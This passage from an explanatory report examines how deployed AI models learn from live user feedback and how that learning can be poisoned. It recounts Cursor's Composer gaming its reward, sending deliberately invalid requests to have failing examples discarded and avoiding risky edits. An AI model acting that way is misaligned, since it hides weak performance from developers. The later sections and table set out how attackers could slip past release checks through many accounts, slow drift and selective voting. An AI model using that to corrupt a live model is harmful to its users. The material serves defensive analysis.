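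*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests on the new version. If it doesn't perform significantly worse than the previous version, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

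Composer also learned to exploit a filter on its training data. It sometimes produces an invalid request when trying to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded these examples. The model learned to send invalid requests when it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so having the example discarded is better than attempting the task. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures. The incentive arose without any hostile user, because the model's own behaviour determined which examples the filter discarded.

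Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, who complain when the model doesn't do its job, so each attempt becomes a bug report. This is reasonable for invalid requests, which users notice, but it doesn't apply to faults that users like, such as flattery, or that an attacker deliberately rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss malicious users either.

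Online shops can learn from purchases as well as conversations. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (August 2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records from Jingyan, a shopping assistant already deployed by the Chinese retailer JD.com. The model learned offline, from real users' conversations and purchases over a fixed period. The researchers first rewarded it for ranking highly the product that the customer had bought. They then used customers' later messages, such as complaints about a recommendation, to teach it how it should have answered.

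In 698 test sessions, the share in which the purchased product ranked first rose from 27 to 42 percent. When another language model graded the replies, the share that resolved a customer's complaint rose from just under 55 to 60 percent. But every customer in the ranking test had made the purchase after talking to the old assistant, so the test doesn't show what they would have bought after seeing the new recommendations. The researchers say their method could support regular updates, but they didn't release the new model to customers or test it against malicious users. A false purchase costs more than a false vote, which discourages casual trolls, but a seller might still find it worthwhile to buy its own product.

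Other operators give less detail about timing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits developer feedback with guiding improvements to the models behind the coding assistant Copilot. That could mean training on individual reactions or just reading complaints and deciding what to change.

### What operators can't see or don't publish

None of these operators confirms that an attacker changed what a live model had learned. Such attacks may not be rare, though, because Microsoft and OpenAI were explaining failures that the public had already noticed, and a company that discovers a successful attack in private has little reason to announce it. It also has a security reason to stay silent. Bursztein advises operators to reveal as little as possible to attackers who are testing a system, and he lists "a few other secret techniques" among Gmail's own defences.

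An operator may also be unaware of an attack. If a few accounts gradually teach a coding model to prefer one insecure library, its users may notice nothing unusual, and the company's average results may keep improving because of everything else the model learns. The failures that become public are therefore mostly sudden, widespread or offensive.

The accounts also lack control groups. To measure the effect of an attack or a defence, an operator would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they include the suspicious data, then compare them on the affected topic. Xu and colleagues came closest by comparing reward models trained with and without the user filter. Google published no such comparison for the four attempts on Gmail, so we can't tell whether its defences stopped the attacks or they would have failed anyway. The accounts show that spammers try to poison filters,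 that many users are hostile to a new chatbot, and that sincere votes can contribute to a harmful update, but they don't provide a contamination rate that an operator could use in a proof.

### Release checks and robust algorithms

Operators mainly describe checks on users and on finished versions of a model, while most of the robust algorithms change how the model learns from each example. But some of the operators' measures resemble methods from the research.

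| Operators' measure | Similar method in the research | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each user's share of the data | Bounded influence, applied to users instead of examples | Use many accounts |
| Compare the new version with the old one | RONI's test of training with and without a message | Change the model slightly in each version |
| Test every version on a golden dataset | A small trusted sample | Target content that the dataset lacks |
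| Drop users who often disagree with a checking model | The same user filter | Vote honestly on everything except the target |
| Restore an earlier version | Restoring the weights after a suspicious task | Avoid detection until the earlier versions are out of date |

Of these operators, only Meta reports using a defence from the research literature, a user filter that its own researchers developed. None reports using the regression algorithms with proven guarantees, the filter for long gradients or a certificate. They may use some of these methods without saying so, but most of the proofs wouldn't cover a large language model, because its loss isn't convex. Release checks work with any kind of model, but they have no comparable guarantee and can detect only the faults they measure.

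A check that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow attack, as can an anomaly detector whose centroid moves a little with each request. Suppose an operator releases a version every five hours and accepts a drop of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy as random variation. After 30 days and 144 versions, accuracy could fall by about 14 points without any version failing the check. Comparing each version with a fixed standard, such as a minimum score on a golden dataset, would prevent this decline, but only for the content in the dataset.

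Restoring an old version works well if the operator notices the problem quickly. OpenAI had to go back only one version, to the model people had used before the faulty update. If Cursor discovered that an attack on Composer had begun a month earlier, it would have to choose between restoring a version from before the attack, which would undo a month of learning from honest users, and retraining without the suspicious data. Retraining requires records of which accounts supplied which examples, and it may also be difficult because the later data came from users responding to the poisoned versions.

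Cursor's training method needs recent data, so the company can't simply add a long delay for inspection. Each update is calculated on the assumption that the suggestions came from the version being updated. If reviewers held the data for a week, users would by then be working with a different version, and the old reactions would be a less accurate guide to improving it. Cursor could pause releases for that week to keep the data relevant, but it would lose the speed that makes this approach attractive. A two-hour cycle also lets an attacker see the effect of false votes 12 or more times a day, whereas Bursztein recommends delaying any feedback that attackers could learn from.
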